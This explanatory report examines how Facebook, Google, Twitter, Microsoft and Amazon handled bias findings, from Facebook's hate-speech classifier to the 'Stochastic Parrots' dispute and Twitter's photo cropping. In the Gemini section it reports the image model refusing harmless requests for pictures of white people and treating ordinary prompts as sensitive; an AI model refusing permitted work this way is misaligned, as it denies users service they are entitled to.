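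| Hate speech subject to removal, from an April 2020 document | White people and men in about 90 percent |

The researchers traced the mismatch to several causes. Facebook's rules were "race-blind", so the software treated insults to white people the same as insults to any other race. The software was also better at finding common, mild insults, such as "men are pigs", than rarer and nastier ones. According to people who knew the project, Facebook also kept the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software could not detect when people were using a slur about their own group in a friendly way.

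The survey's top ten depended on which 75 posts the researchers chose. It is unclear what period the 90 percent figure covers, and the figure may partly reflect how common insults to men are. But users' unprompted reports are consistent with the survey, which makes the mismatch hard to dismiss.

Facebook's public statistics did not reveal the problem. The company said in 2019 that its software found more than 80 percent of hate speech before anyone reported it, but this was a percentage of the hate speech that Facebook removed. If users posted 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removed 50 of them, 47 before anyone complained, the company could truthfully report a rate of 94 percent, although 950 of the comments would still be there. This example uses reported figures. Zuckerberg gave Congress a figure of 94 percent in 2020, while some employees estimated that Facebook removed as little as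 5 percent of hate speech, according to Lima, in *Former Facebook Auditor Says Whistleblower’s Claims Have ‘Revived’ Civil Rights Concerns*. Facebook responded that hate speech made up less than 1 percent of the content people viewed.

### The plan that executives rejected

In December 2019 the researchers were ready to take their findings to leaders including Kaplan and Monika Bickert, who ran global policy management. They proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone. Users could report other hateful posts, and moderators would review them. The researchers hoped to add more groups once they had retrained the software.

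Kaplan and other executives reviewed the plan in February 2020 and rejected its most substantial parts. Three people told the Post that the executives thought it protected too few groups and would expose Facebook to criticism. Under the plan, for example, Facebook would no longer have automatically deleted comments about women or Mexicans. In a document prepared for Kaplan, a policy executive also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist because they regarded hate towards trans people as an expression of opinion.

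Executives did approve one part. In October 2020, engineers told a small group of colleagues that Facebook's software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about white people, men or Americans. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them. The software was now deleting about 10,000 fewer posts a day, according to documents that Dwoskin and colleagues saw.

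Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, defended the decision to reject the rest of the plan. He said the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of "statements of inferiority about women or expressions of contempt about multiracial people".

He was right about women. Women and Mexicans were also among the targets of the ten posts that users rated worst, so the plan would have weakened protection for groups that the survey showed were under attack. Facebook would have struggled to explain why its software deleted an insult to one group immediately but left a similar insult to another until someone complained.

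But the loss would probably have been smaller than Stone implied. Threats would still have been deleted automatically. Facebook also told its civil rights auditors that its software deleted a post without human review only if the post was nearly identical to one that moderators had already removed or closely matched a common attack. Otherwise, the software alerted a human reviewer. Facebook could therefore have ended automatic deletion for some groups and still looked for attacks on them.

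Stone's other example is puzzling, because people of mixed race were among the five groups the plan would have protected. He could still be right if the plan covered only some kinds of attack on them, but the Post reported no such limit.

The part that Facebook adopted also undercuts the argument. It reduced automated removals by thousands a day and treated insults to white people differently from insults to Black people, so executives were willing to accept both. They disagreed with the researchers about which removals to give up. A possible compromise was to keep automatic deletion for women and Mexicans while improving the software for the five groups. Stone did not explain why Facebook could not do that.

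Stone's reply also bears on the charge that Kaplan gave in to conservatives. He said Kaplan had objected because the software would stop removing some hate speech. The evidence for the reasons executives gave comes from the three unnamed people, whose account largely agrees with Stone's. The document proves that a policy executive raised the risk of a backlash, but not that this risk decided the matter.

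Others who knew the project said that Facebook's half-measures left minorities more likely to encounter racist language. That may be true compared with the full plan, but no published measurement supports it. The change may have helped some Black users, because the software had often deleted their posts about racism for criticising white people. Arisha Hatch of Color of Change, a civil rights group, called the change "confirmation of what we've been demanding for years". But some Black users told Dwoskin and colleagues in late 2020 that Facebook was removing more of their posts than before.

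### What the civil rights auditors were not told

While the project was under way, outside auditors led by Laura Murphy, a civil rights expert, were examining Facebook's record at the company's request. Facebook's *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) described the company as the first in social media to undertake an audit of this kind.

In their final report, published five months after executives rejected the WoW plan, the auditors wrote that Facebook "does not capture data" on which groups were attacked in the hate speech its moderators removed. They reasoned that the company therefore had no specific figures on how much hate each group faced or which attacks its rules missed. They recommended that Facebook start collecting this information, and gave hatred of Muslims as an example of a problem that civil rights groups had raised for years without data to document it.

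Facebook's researchers had already produced some of these figures. Among the posts that users reported as most harmful, they knew what share attacked Muslims, Jews, Black people and LGBTQ people. Murphy told the Post that she was "not asserting nefarious intent" but found it deeply concerning that nobody had shared such figures with the auditors. Stone said Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness".

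Facebook's answer to the auditors may have been literally true. Moderators may not have recorded the target of each post they removed, and researchers could have worked out the proportions by labelling a sample. But an auditor who heard that answer would reasonably conclude that Facebook had no such figures.

The company did disclose some problems. In 2019 the auditors reported that Facebook was removing too many posts in which people spoke out against discrimination, and their final report mentions Facebook's own analysis of Black users' posts that the company had removed by mistake. The missing figures were about the opposite error, abuse that the software left up.

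This mattered to people outside the company because Facebook had often asked them for proof. Rashad Robinson, the president of Color of Change, said that when he complained about moderation, Facebook's representatives would deny the problem and ask, "Do you have data to support that?"

Roy Austin, Facebook's vice president for civil rights, responded to Murphy's later criticism by saying that few other companies had supported an independent civil rights audit and published the results. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the auditors had to recommend research that Facebook's staff had already begun.

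## What happened when Google's researchers and reviewers objected?

Google's best-documented dispute over fairness began in November 2020, when managers told employees to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Within three months, both leaders of the Ethical AI team no longer worked at Google. In 2023, two reviewers reportedly tried to stop Google from releasing its chatbot Bard. In 2024, Google released an image generator with a badly tested correction for bias.

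These are different failures. When managers suppress a paper, outsiders lose information but products stay the same. When they overrule a launch review, people may start using a product that reviewers thought was unsafe. A poor correction may come from people who accepted a finding and tried to act on it.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the company's responsible AI teams attended, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of these models. She hadn't, so they decided to write a paper together. Five of the seven authors worked at Google, including Gebru and her co-leader, Margaret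 Mitchell.

They ran no experiments of their own and drew on earlier studies. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that text from the internet over-represents some people's views, however much of it a company collects. They described how this happens at each stage:

- **Writing.** OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that Reddit users had posted. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29.
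- **Staying.** Harassment drives some people off the large sites. Twitter had suspended people who received death threats while the accounts that sent them stayed up.
- **Cleaning.** The makers of one large collection threw out every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This gets rid of pornography, but also of pages that LGBTQ people write for each other.

A model then learns the associations in whatever text is left. Bender and colleagues cited a study which found that BERT, a language model Google uses in its search engine, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Companies can test for such biases, but Bender and colleagues pointed out that testers find only what they think to look for, and that measuring tools such as Jigsaw's Perspective may be biased too.

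Their main remedy was for developers to set a budget for documenting training data and collect only as much text as it would cover. This advice was unwelcome at a company racing to build larger models, because following it would probably have meant using far less text.

The title comes from the paper's description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Language models have since become far more capable than this suggests. The argument about bias doesn't depend on that description, though, because a model can repeat a stereotype whether or not it understands the words.

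### The order to withdraw the paper

Google's researchers needed internal approval before they could publish. Accounts differ on when Google approved Gebru's paper, but in both it did so before objecting. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for review on October 7 and got approval a day later. According to VentureBeat (2020), her supporters wrote in an open letter that a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, first approved it in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it.

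On November 19 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Bengio a document criticizing the paper and told him to read it aloud to Gebru rather than send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the unnamed critics suggested no specific edits but complained that the paper handled some topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems in the paper, a claim nobody outside the company could check.

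Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia then asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names from it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Google had previously watered down her team's results after conversations with its publicity and policy staff, and that she had expected the same this time.

Simonite could not find out who decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, Google's oldest and most powerful businesses. Others suspected a turf battle with responsible AI teams that had closer ties to product managers. Google attributed the secrecy to managers' fear that Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

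### Did Gebru resign?

On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after making sure her departure wouldn't destabilise her team.

Gebru sent the second email to an internal mailing list for women and allies at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that included her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. She accused the company of silencing marginalised people, told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to apply pressure from outside.

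Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, heard the news from a member of her team.

Google says that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that she had set conditions for staying and that the company respected her decision to leave. Gebru says that Google fired her. She had said she would talk to her manager about "a last date" if Google refused her conditions, but she told reporters that this was a threat to resign, not an offer, according to Alabama Public Radio.

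The first email partly supports Google's account, because Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms. But she hadn't set a date, and she wanted time for a handover. Google chose the date, cut off her email account and cited her conduct in a separate message. An employer doesn't need to cite misconduct to accept a resignation, so "dismissed" is more accurate than "resigned".

Not everyone at Google sympathised with Gebru. One researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and that some colleagues avoided certain technical subjects in case she drew them into an argument about race or gender. Some people who thought she had behaved badly still considered Google's response clumsy. By December 15 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal.

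### Testing Dean's objections

Dean also gave his reasons for rejecting the paper in his email to staff. One was that the authors had shared it a day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. The dates reported in Vice fit his complaint about the short notice. But Gebru's supporters cited internal data showing that 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline, so Google evidently didn't enforce the rule very strictly.

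Dean's other objection was that the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a copy of the draft, reported that the draft did mention work on shrinking models and measuring their biases, but argued that this work was not enough.

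The published paper is an imperfect test of Dean's criticism because Bender and colleagues revised it after the dispute. The draft had 128 references and the final version has 158. In the final version, at least, they discussed tools for tracking energy use and smaller versions of BERT that sometimes outperformed the original.

Dean's objection to the paper's carbon figure was better founded. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that training a single model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 Google researchers, including Dean, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The estimate was for an automated search for a good model design, and Strubell's team assumed that Google had tested the candidate designs at full size, when it had used a smaller task to save time and money. This misunderstanding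 made the estimate nearly 19 times too high for an average organisation. It was 88 times too high for Google, which had more efficient equipment and data centres.

The correction came out about five months after the dispute, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it in their draft. Dean and his co-authors also conceded that the use of a smaller task may not have been obvious to outsiders. If a reviewer at Google knew the right figure in November 2020, the simplest solution was to give it to Gebru.

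Nor does one bad estimate make the environmental worry baseless, as the other figures in the Google paper show:

| Activity | Carbon dioxide equivalent, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Design search, Strubell's estimate | 284 |
| Design search, Google's correction | 3.2 |
| Training GShard-600B, Google's translation model | 4.3 |
| Training Meena, Google's chatbot | 96 |
| Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | 552 |
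| Return flight of a full-size passenger jet, San Francisco to New York | 180 |

Dean was right that efficient design matters a great deal. GShard had more than three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3 but produced less than a hundredth of the emissions. But training GPT-3 emitted almost twice as much as the mistaken estimate he objected to.

His complaint about bias also has some merit. Bender and colleagues wrote at length about preventing bias by choosing and documenting data carefully, but said little about reducing it in models that were already trained. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a section on that. Other critics called the paper one-sided. Bender answered in an interview with Tech Brew (2021) that most research on language models discussed only their benefits. The final version considers some benefits, such as better automatic captions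 for deaf people.

All these faults were fixable. According to the supporters' letter, managers ordered the withdrawal more than a month before the final text was due. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 under four names. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a play on Margaret Mitchell. A note at the end says that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than a survey of existing research would usually get.

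### Mitchell's dismissal and the promised reforms

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism at Google had contributed to Gebru's removal. Sources inside the company told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for her notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. The script triggered a security system, and Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19.

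Google said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies by Meg Mitchell. It accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). It also said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that Google was punishing her and her team for the trauma it had caused by firing Gebru, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

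Mitchell's case is weaker evidence of suppression than Gebru's. Copying colleagues' private data is a serious breach at most companies, and Mitchell's script was unrelated to any finding about a product. But she had publicly criticised Google for weeks, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible AI teams the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Croak had asked Gebru for a copy of "Stochastic Parrots", but the dispute began before Gebru could send it. Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell and whom they regarded as an ally, left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google.

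Dean apologised to employees for not handling Gebru's exit more sensitively. Google promised to consider progress on workforce diversity when rating executives and to hire more human resources staff, according to NDTV. These measures addressed some of Gebru's complaints about the workplace but did little to help researchers whose findings were unwelcome. Gebru had also asked for a more transparent review of research. Dean promised firmer guidance on research priorities, and a Google source told Simonite that this would give lawyers, product teams and other specialists more say over projects on sensitive or commercial subjects. Reviews were therefore likely to become more extensive.

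### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had already been tightening its control over research. In December 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed a "sensitive topics" review that employees said had begun in June. The review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included bias in Google's own services, and studying that might be a large part of a fairness team's work.

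Dave and Dastin described three papers that changed during internal review:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | The draft warned of discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says such systems can promote fairness and diversity of content. |
| Understanding foreign languages | The authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. |
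| Personal data and copyrighted text that language models reveal | The authors removed a discussion of possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law. |

A senior manager told the researchers who wrote the first paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the paper about personal data, complained in a long internal email about changes that company lawyers had made. Simonite reports that he compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

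Some of this is ordinary caution. Most companies would stop engineers from publishing a claim that a product might be illegal, and Carlini's team still published its main result. The change to the recommendation paper is harder to defend, because the published version described benefits where the draft had warned of harms. Mitchell, who was still at Google when the report appeared, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to proper peer review would amount to censorship.

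Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. By that count, Google allowed a lot of research on the subject, but the count doesn't indicate how much of it criticised Google's products or what reviewers had removed. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through the sensitive topics process, so Google's intervention in that paper may have been separate from the process.

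### The risk assessment of Bard

The dispute over Bard concerned a product that Google was about to release. ChatGPT had become very popular after OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and Google's executives wanted a competitor quickly. Bloomberg later reported that Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her staff that December that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. She said products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness.

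In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google not release Bard, because they believed it produced false and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported this the following month, citing two people who knew about the process. These people said that Gennai had removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Bloomberg described other employees' tests, in which Bard's advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone.

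Gennai disputed this account. She told The New York Times that she corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added risks to it rather than removing any. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to release it. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the assessment to a group of senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

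Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document, and her explanation implies that a recommendation against release did not belong in it. They disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller, and only a comparison of the two versions could settle that.

Gennai's argument about experiments matters more for other reviewers. Under Google's 2021 rule, Bard needed a full review, and reviewers normally decided whether a project could go ahead. If calling a product an experiment takes that decision away, reviewers can't stop the new and uncertain products that most need checking. Gennai could fairly answer that senior leaders had the authority to decide, and that a case this important should be escalated to them. But those leaders needed to know that two reviewers had opposed the release, and The New York Times' sources said Gennai had deleted the reviewers' objection.

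The reviewers were mainly worried about accuracy and safety, so executives weren't rejecting a finding of bias. The case still matters to fairness work because the same team also checked products for unfair bias, and a manager who can remove these objections from a review can also remove objections about bias.

### Gemini's historically false pictures

In February 2024 Google let users of Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, generate pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 got pictures that included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Others got similarly inaccurate pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Some users also found that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people. Within weeks of the launch, Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

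Google had tried to correct a real bias of the kind it had found in Imagen, its earlier image generator. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. He wrote that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

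Raghavan identified two errors. Google had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people would clearly be wrong, and the model had become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said a few days later that the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing.

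A narrow test could miss the problem. Suppose testers request 100 pictures each of doctors, footballers and people walking dogs, and check that every set includes people of several races. The tuned model would pass, and would look much better than Imagen did. The fault appears only when someone requests people from a particular place and time, or names a race. To catch it, testers would also need to make requests for which a mix of races would be wrong.

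Critics of fairness work thought the problem was more than inadequate testing. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in his newsletter *Stratechery* that Google had let employees put their politics ahead of making a good product. He called for the removal of the leaders who had allowed this, including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Mitchell argued nearly the opposite in *Time*, saying that Google had done too little ethical AI work. She said developers should have worked out in advance how people might use the product, including for historical scenes.

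The pictures support part of the critics' case. A system that draws a Black teacher on request but refuses to draw a white one treats people differently by race, which is the kind of fault fairness teams exist to find. The failure also shows that a company can pursue diversity so carelessly that it misleads its users. But the pictures can't prove Thompson's claim about employees' motives, and removing the correction would probably have brought back the skew in Imagen. Mitchell had an obvious interest in defending her field, but her explanation fits better with what Raghavan and Brin said had gone wrong. Neither man said whether a fairness team had designed the correction, or whether anyone had warned against releasing it.

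## When have fairness teams changed a product?

In May 2021 Twitter stopped automatically cropping ordinary photos in its phone apps, after its fairness team, META, measured a bias in the model that chose the crops. Few other product changes are as well documented. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon have also dropped features or turned down projects at least partly because of bias, but a fairness team wasn't always the cause.

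### Twitter's photo crops

Twitter began using the model in 2018 to keep photos a consistent size and let users see more tweets at a glance. The model predicted saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture first, and its developers had trained it on public records of eye movements. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the software divided a photo into a grid, scored every point for saliency, and trimmed the height or width to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the left and right sides scored almost the same, it kept the middle.

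Complaints about Twitter's image previews began in September 2020, when a man posted a picture and the preview cut out his Black colleague, according to Boykis, who writes the newsletter *Normcore Tech*. Another user got a similar result with a picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes how other users then ran their own experiments. One user compared 92 pairs of faces, which was more systematic than posting single examples, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

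Twitter replied on October 1 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company said it had tested the model on 200 composite pictures for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. It still promised to rely less on automatic cropping, and conceded that it should have foreseen the potential for harm when it designed the feature.

Two hundred pictures were too few to reliably detect a small bias, because the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 7 percentage points. If the model chose white faces 54 percent of the time, it would choose them in about 108 of the 200 pictures, which an unbiased model could easily do by chance.

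Two META researchers and a colleague from the team that improves Twitter's content models then ran a much larger test. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records people's sex and ethnic group. For each pair of groups, they joined two randomly chosen photos side by side, recorded which person had the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 10,000 times. The first four results below come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) and the last from Yee and colleagues.

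| Comparison | Group chosen more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. The margin of error was now about one point, so none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. Users had complained mostly about race, but the gap between the sexes was larger.

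The seriousness of the racial gap depends on the standard used to judge it. The model chose Black people 46 percent of the time and white people 54 percent. That ratio of 85 percent would pass the four-fifths test used in American hiring, which requires at least 80 percent, but the ratio of 75 percent between Black and white women would not.

Yee and colleagues suspected that the model was responding to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. When the researchers scored each photo separately before comparing the scores, the gap between white and Black women shrank, and the model favoured Black men over white men. When the user who had compared 92 pairs put the faces on a white background, the model favoured Black people. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, and the researchers did not check whether the eye-movement records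 were biased.

The software also exaggerated small differences. If it scored two people in a photo 0.51 and 0.50, it would crop the photo to show only the first. Everyone who posted that photo would get the same crop, so a widely shared picture could show one person to millions of users and leave out the other.

Users had also complained that some crops showed women's bodies instead of their faces. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, about three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. This was equally rare for men and women. Yee and colleagues pointed out that such a crop could still demean a woman, because people who saw it wouldn't know the model had picked out a shirt number.

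The researchers considered ways to keep the model, such as choosing among the high-scoring points at random or cropping around their average. They recommended dropping the model because equal rates would not solve the whole problem. Leaving a Black person out of a picture of software engineers means something different from leaving the same person out of a picture of criminals, and the model could not distinguish the two cases. They preferred showing the whole photo where possible.

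Twitter tried this with a small group of users in March 2021 and extended it to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps in May. People could see exactly how a photo would look before they posted it. Very long or wide photos were harder to display in full. The company gave up some consistency and some space on the screen, but it reported that users in the trial had liked the change.

Twitter's META team was only partly responsible for the change. Users' complaints must have started the process, because Twitter made its promise in October 2020 and the researchers didn't collect their photos until November. The team contributed by replacing a reassuring but inadequate test with a better one and explaining why a more balanced model would not be enough.

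### The bias bounty

In the summer of 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding harms in its cropping model, much as software companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws. It gave contestants the model's code. Tech Brew (2021) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, META's director, and Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team, ran the contest and awarded $7,000 in all. Contestants had only a week, from July 30 to August 6, according to ForkLog.

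Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the top prize of $3,500. He used AI to make realistic variations of the same faces and checked how the scores changed. Scores generally rose as a face became younger, thinner or lighter-skinned, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. This method has an advantage over comparing photos of different celebrities because fewer things vary at once.

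Other contestants found that the model tended to crop out elderly and disabled people and was biased against Arabic writing, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Another entry showed that the model favored emoji with lighter skin. META's study had covered only race and sex, so for a small sum Twitter learned about several biases its staff had not measured. But the contest began more than two months after the main product change, so while it shows that outsiders can find bias, it is weaker evidence that their findings change products.

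### Features that Google and Facebook left out

In January 2018 a research scientist at Google typed "I am meeting an investor next week" into Smart Compose, a then unreleased Gmail feature that finishes users' sentences. It suggested asking, "Do you want to meet him?" The product team, about 15 engineers and designers, tried several ways to remove the bias, but none worked well enough. Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’ from its new AI* reports that the team then blocked all suggestions of gendered pronouns.

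Google told Mashable that the block was in place when Smart Compose launched that May. It affected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions, so Google lost very little. The change was a success for fairness work, but Google's AI ethics team deserves only part of the credit, because a researcher noticed the bias by chance and the product team decided what to do about it. The ethics team supplied tests that helped engineers look for new biases.

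A dedicated team played a larger part at Facebook Dating. According to PC Gamer, Facebook's Responsible Innovation team (separate from Google's team of the same name) advised the dating service not to let users filter possible partners by race. The service left the filter out. ADN America reports that other dating apps soon did the same and that the team promoted the decision as one of its achievements.

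The bias in this case would have come from users, and the filter would have helped them exclude whole groups. Without it, people can still reject others by race one at a time, and some users from minorities may want a filter to find partners who share their background. Facebook could settle the question with little disruption because nobody relied on the feature yet.

### Business that Google Cloud turned down

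The most expensive decision may have been one that outsiders did not learn about for almost a year. In September 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud business for help using AI to decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it.

The request went to Google Cloud's committee for custom projects, which then had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), they voted unanimously against it in October because they thought a model trained on past lending would probably repeat past discrimination. The committee also barred all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

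The committee acted on a prediction of bias, since nobody had yet built the model and measured it. Such a prediction would do little to persuade most product teams, but the committee could act on one because it had the power to refuse a deal and its members included managers from the business. It told sales staff that Google still hoped to develop credit products once research on bias had advanced.

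The same committee rejected a customer's plan to estimate callers' stress from their voices and breathing. Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google Cloud, said the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*). In 2020 Google's senior executive council had also held back new services for reading emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

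Google's reviewers also stopped some products for reasons other than bias. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reports that they prevented the release of image generators and voice-synthesis programs over concerns about fake pictures and recordings of real people. By the end of 2023, however, Google had decided to offer realistic generated pictures of people, with strict testing and filters.

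### Microsoft's face service

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would stop guessing people's emotions, gender and age, and details such as facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access to these features immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Activists and academics had been criticising such software for years (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*).

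Microsoft (2022) explained that experts disagree about what an emotion is, and that the link between facial expressions and feelings varies between regions and groups. It also feared that customers could use guesses about emotions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The company made the change to comply with its revised Responsible AI Standard, so its responsible AI staff had a direct role. But they were responding to arguments outsiders had already made, and outside researchers had also advised the company.

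Microsoft withdrew the product but kept using the model behind it in tools for disabled people, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the user's surroundings aloud. That exception is sensible. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* urged people to read the announcement carefully, because the promise on emotions covered only "open-ended" access for customers.

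### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software to pick the best job applicants from their CVs. The team, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for different jobs and places and trained them on ten years of applications, mostly from men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on men's CVs, such as "executed".

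By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for technical jobs were biased. Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team building the models by early 2017.

Dastin's five anonymous sources said Amazon scrapped the tool not only because it was sexist but also because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Executives would probably have dropped it even if it had treated men and women equally, though people often cite sexism as the only reason. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

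The Amazon case shows that engineers can find bias without a fairness team. It is poor evidence that bias alone will end a project. Amazon later formed a new team to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### What the cases have in common

| Change | Who raised the problem | Cost to the company | Public pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter shows whole photos | Users | Less consistent photos, fewer tweets on screen | Intense |
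| Gmail blocks gendered pronouns | A research scientist | Under 1% of suggestions | On Google generally |
| Facebook Dating omits a race filter | Responsible Innovation team | One search option | None reported |
| Google Cloud refuses credit scoring | Review committee | Possible entry to a market worth billions | None reported |
| Microsoft ends emotion and gender guesses | Academics and activists | Some features of a paid service | Years of criticism |
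| Amazon drops its recruiting tool | Its engineers | A project that was failing anyway | None reported |

None of these decisions greatly reduced existing revenue. Google Cloud gave up the most, but that was future income. Twitter's crop affected how the feed looked, but not which tweets people saw. By contrast, the proposals that Facebook's executives rejected would have changed how the company ranked or removed posts. LinkedIn's re-ranking of job candidates did change a central product, but LinkedIn adopted it after a trial showed almost no effect on recruiters' messages.

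Public attention mattered most when a product was already in use. Twitter and Microsoft changed live products after outsiders criticised them, while Google and Facebook made their less public decisions before release, when staff could still change plans easily. LinkedIn is again an exception, because tests by its own researchers led to the change.

It also helps if outsiders can test the product. Anyone with a Twitter account could upload two faces and post the result, but no borrower could have tested a credit model inside a bank. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in companies and governments. They similarly found that public access to an algorithm and the visibility of criticism affected whether its owner abandoned it. Owners had dropped the algorithm in 24 of the 40 cases, but that isn't a general success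 rate, because the researchers chose cases with extensive public documentation.

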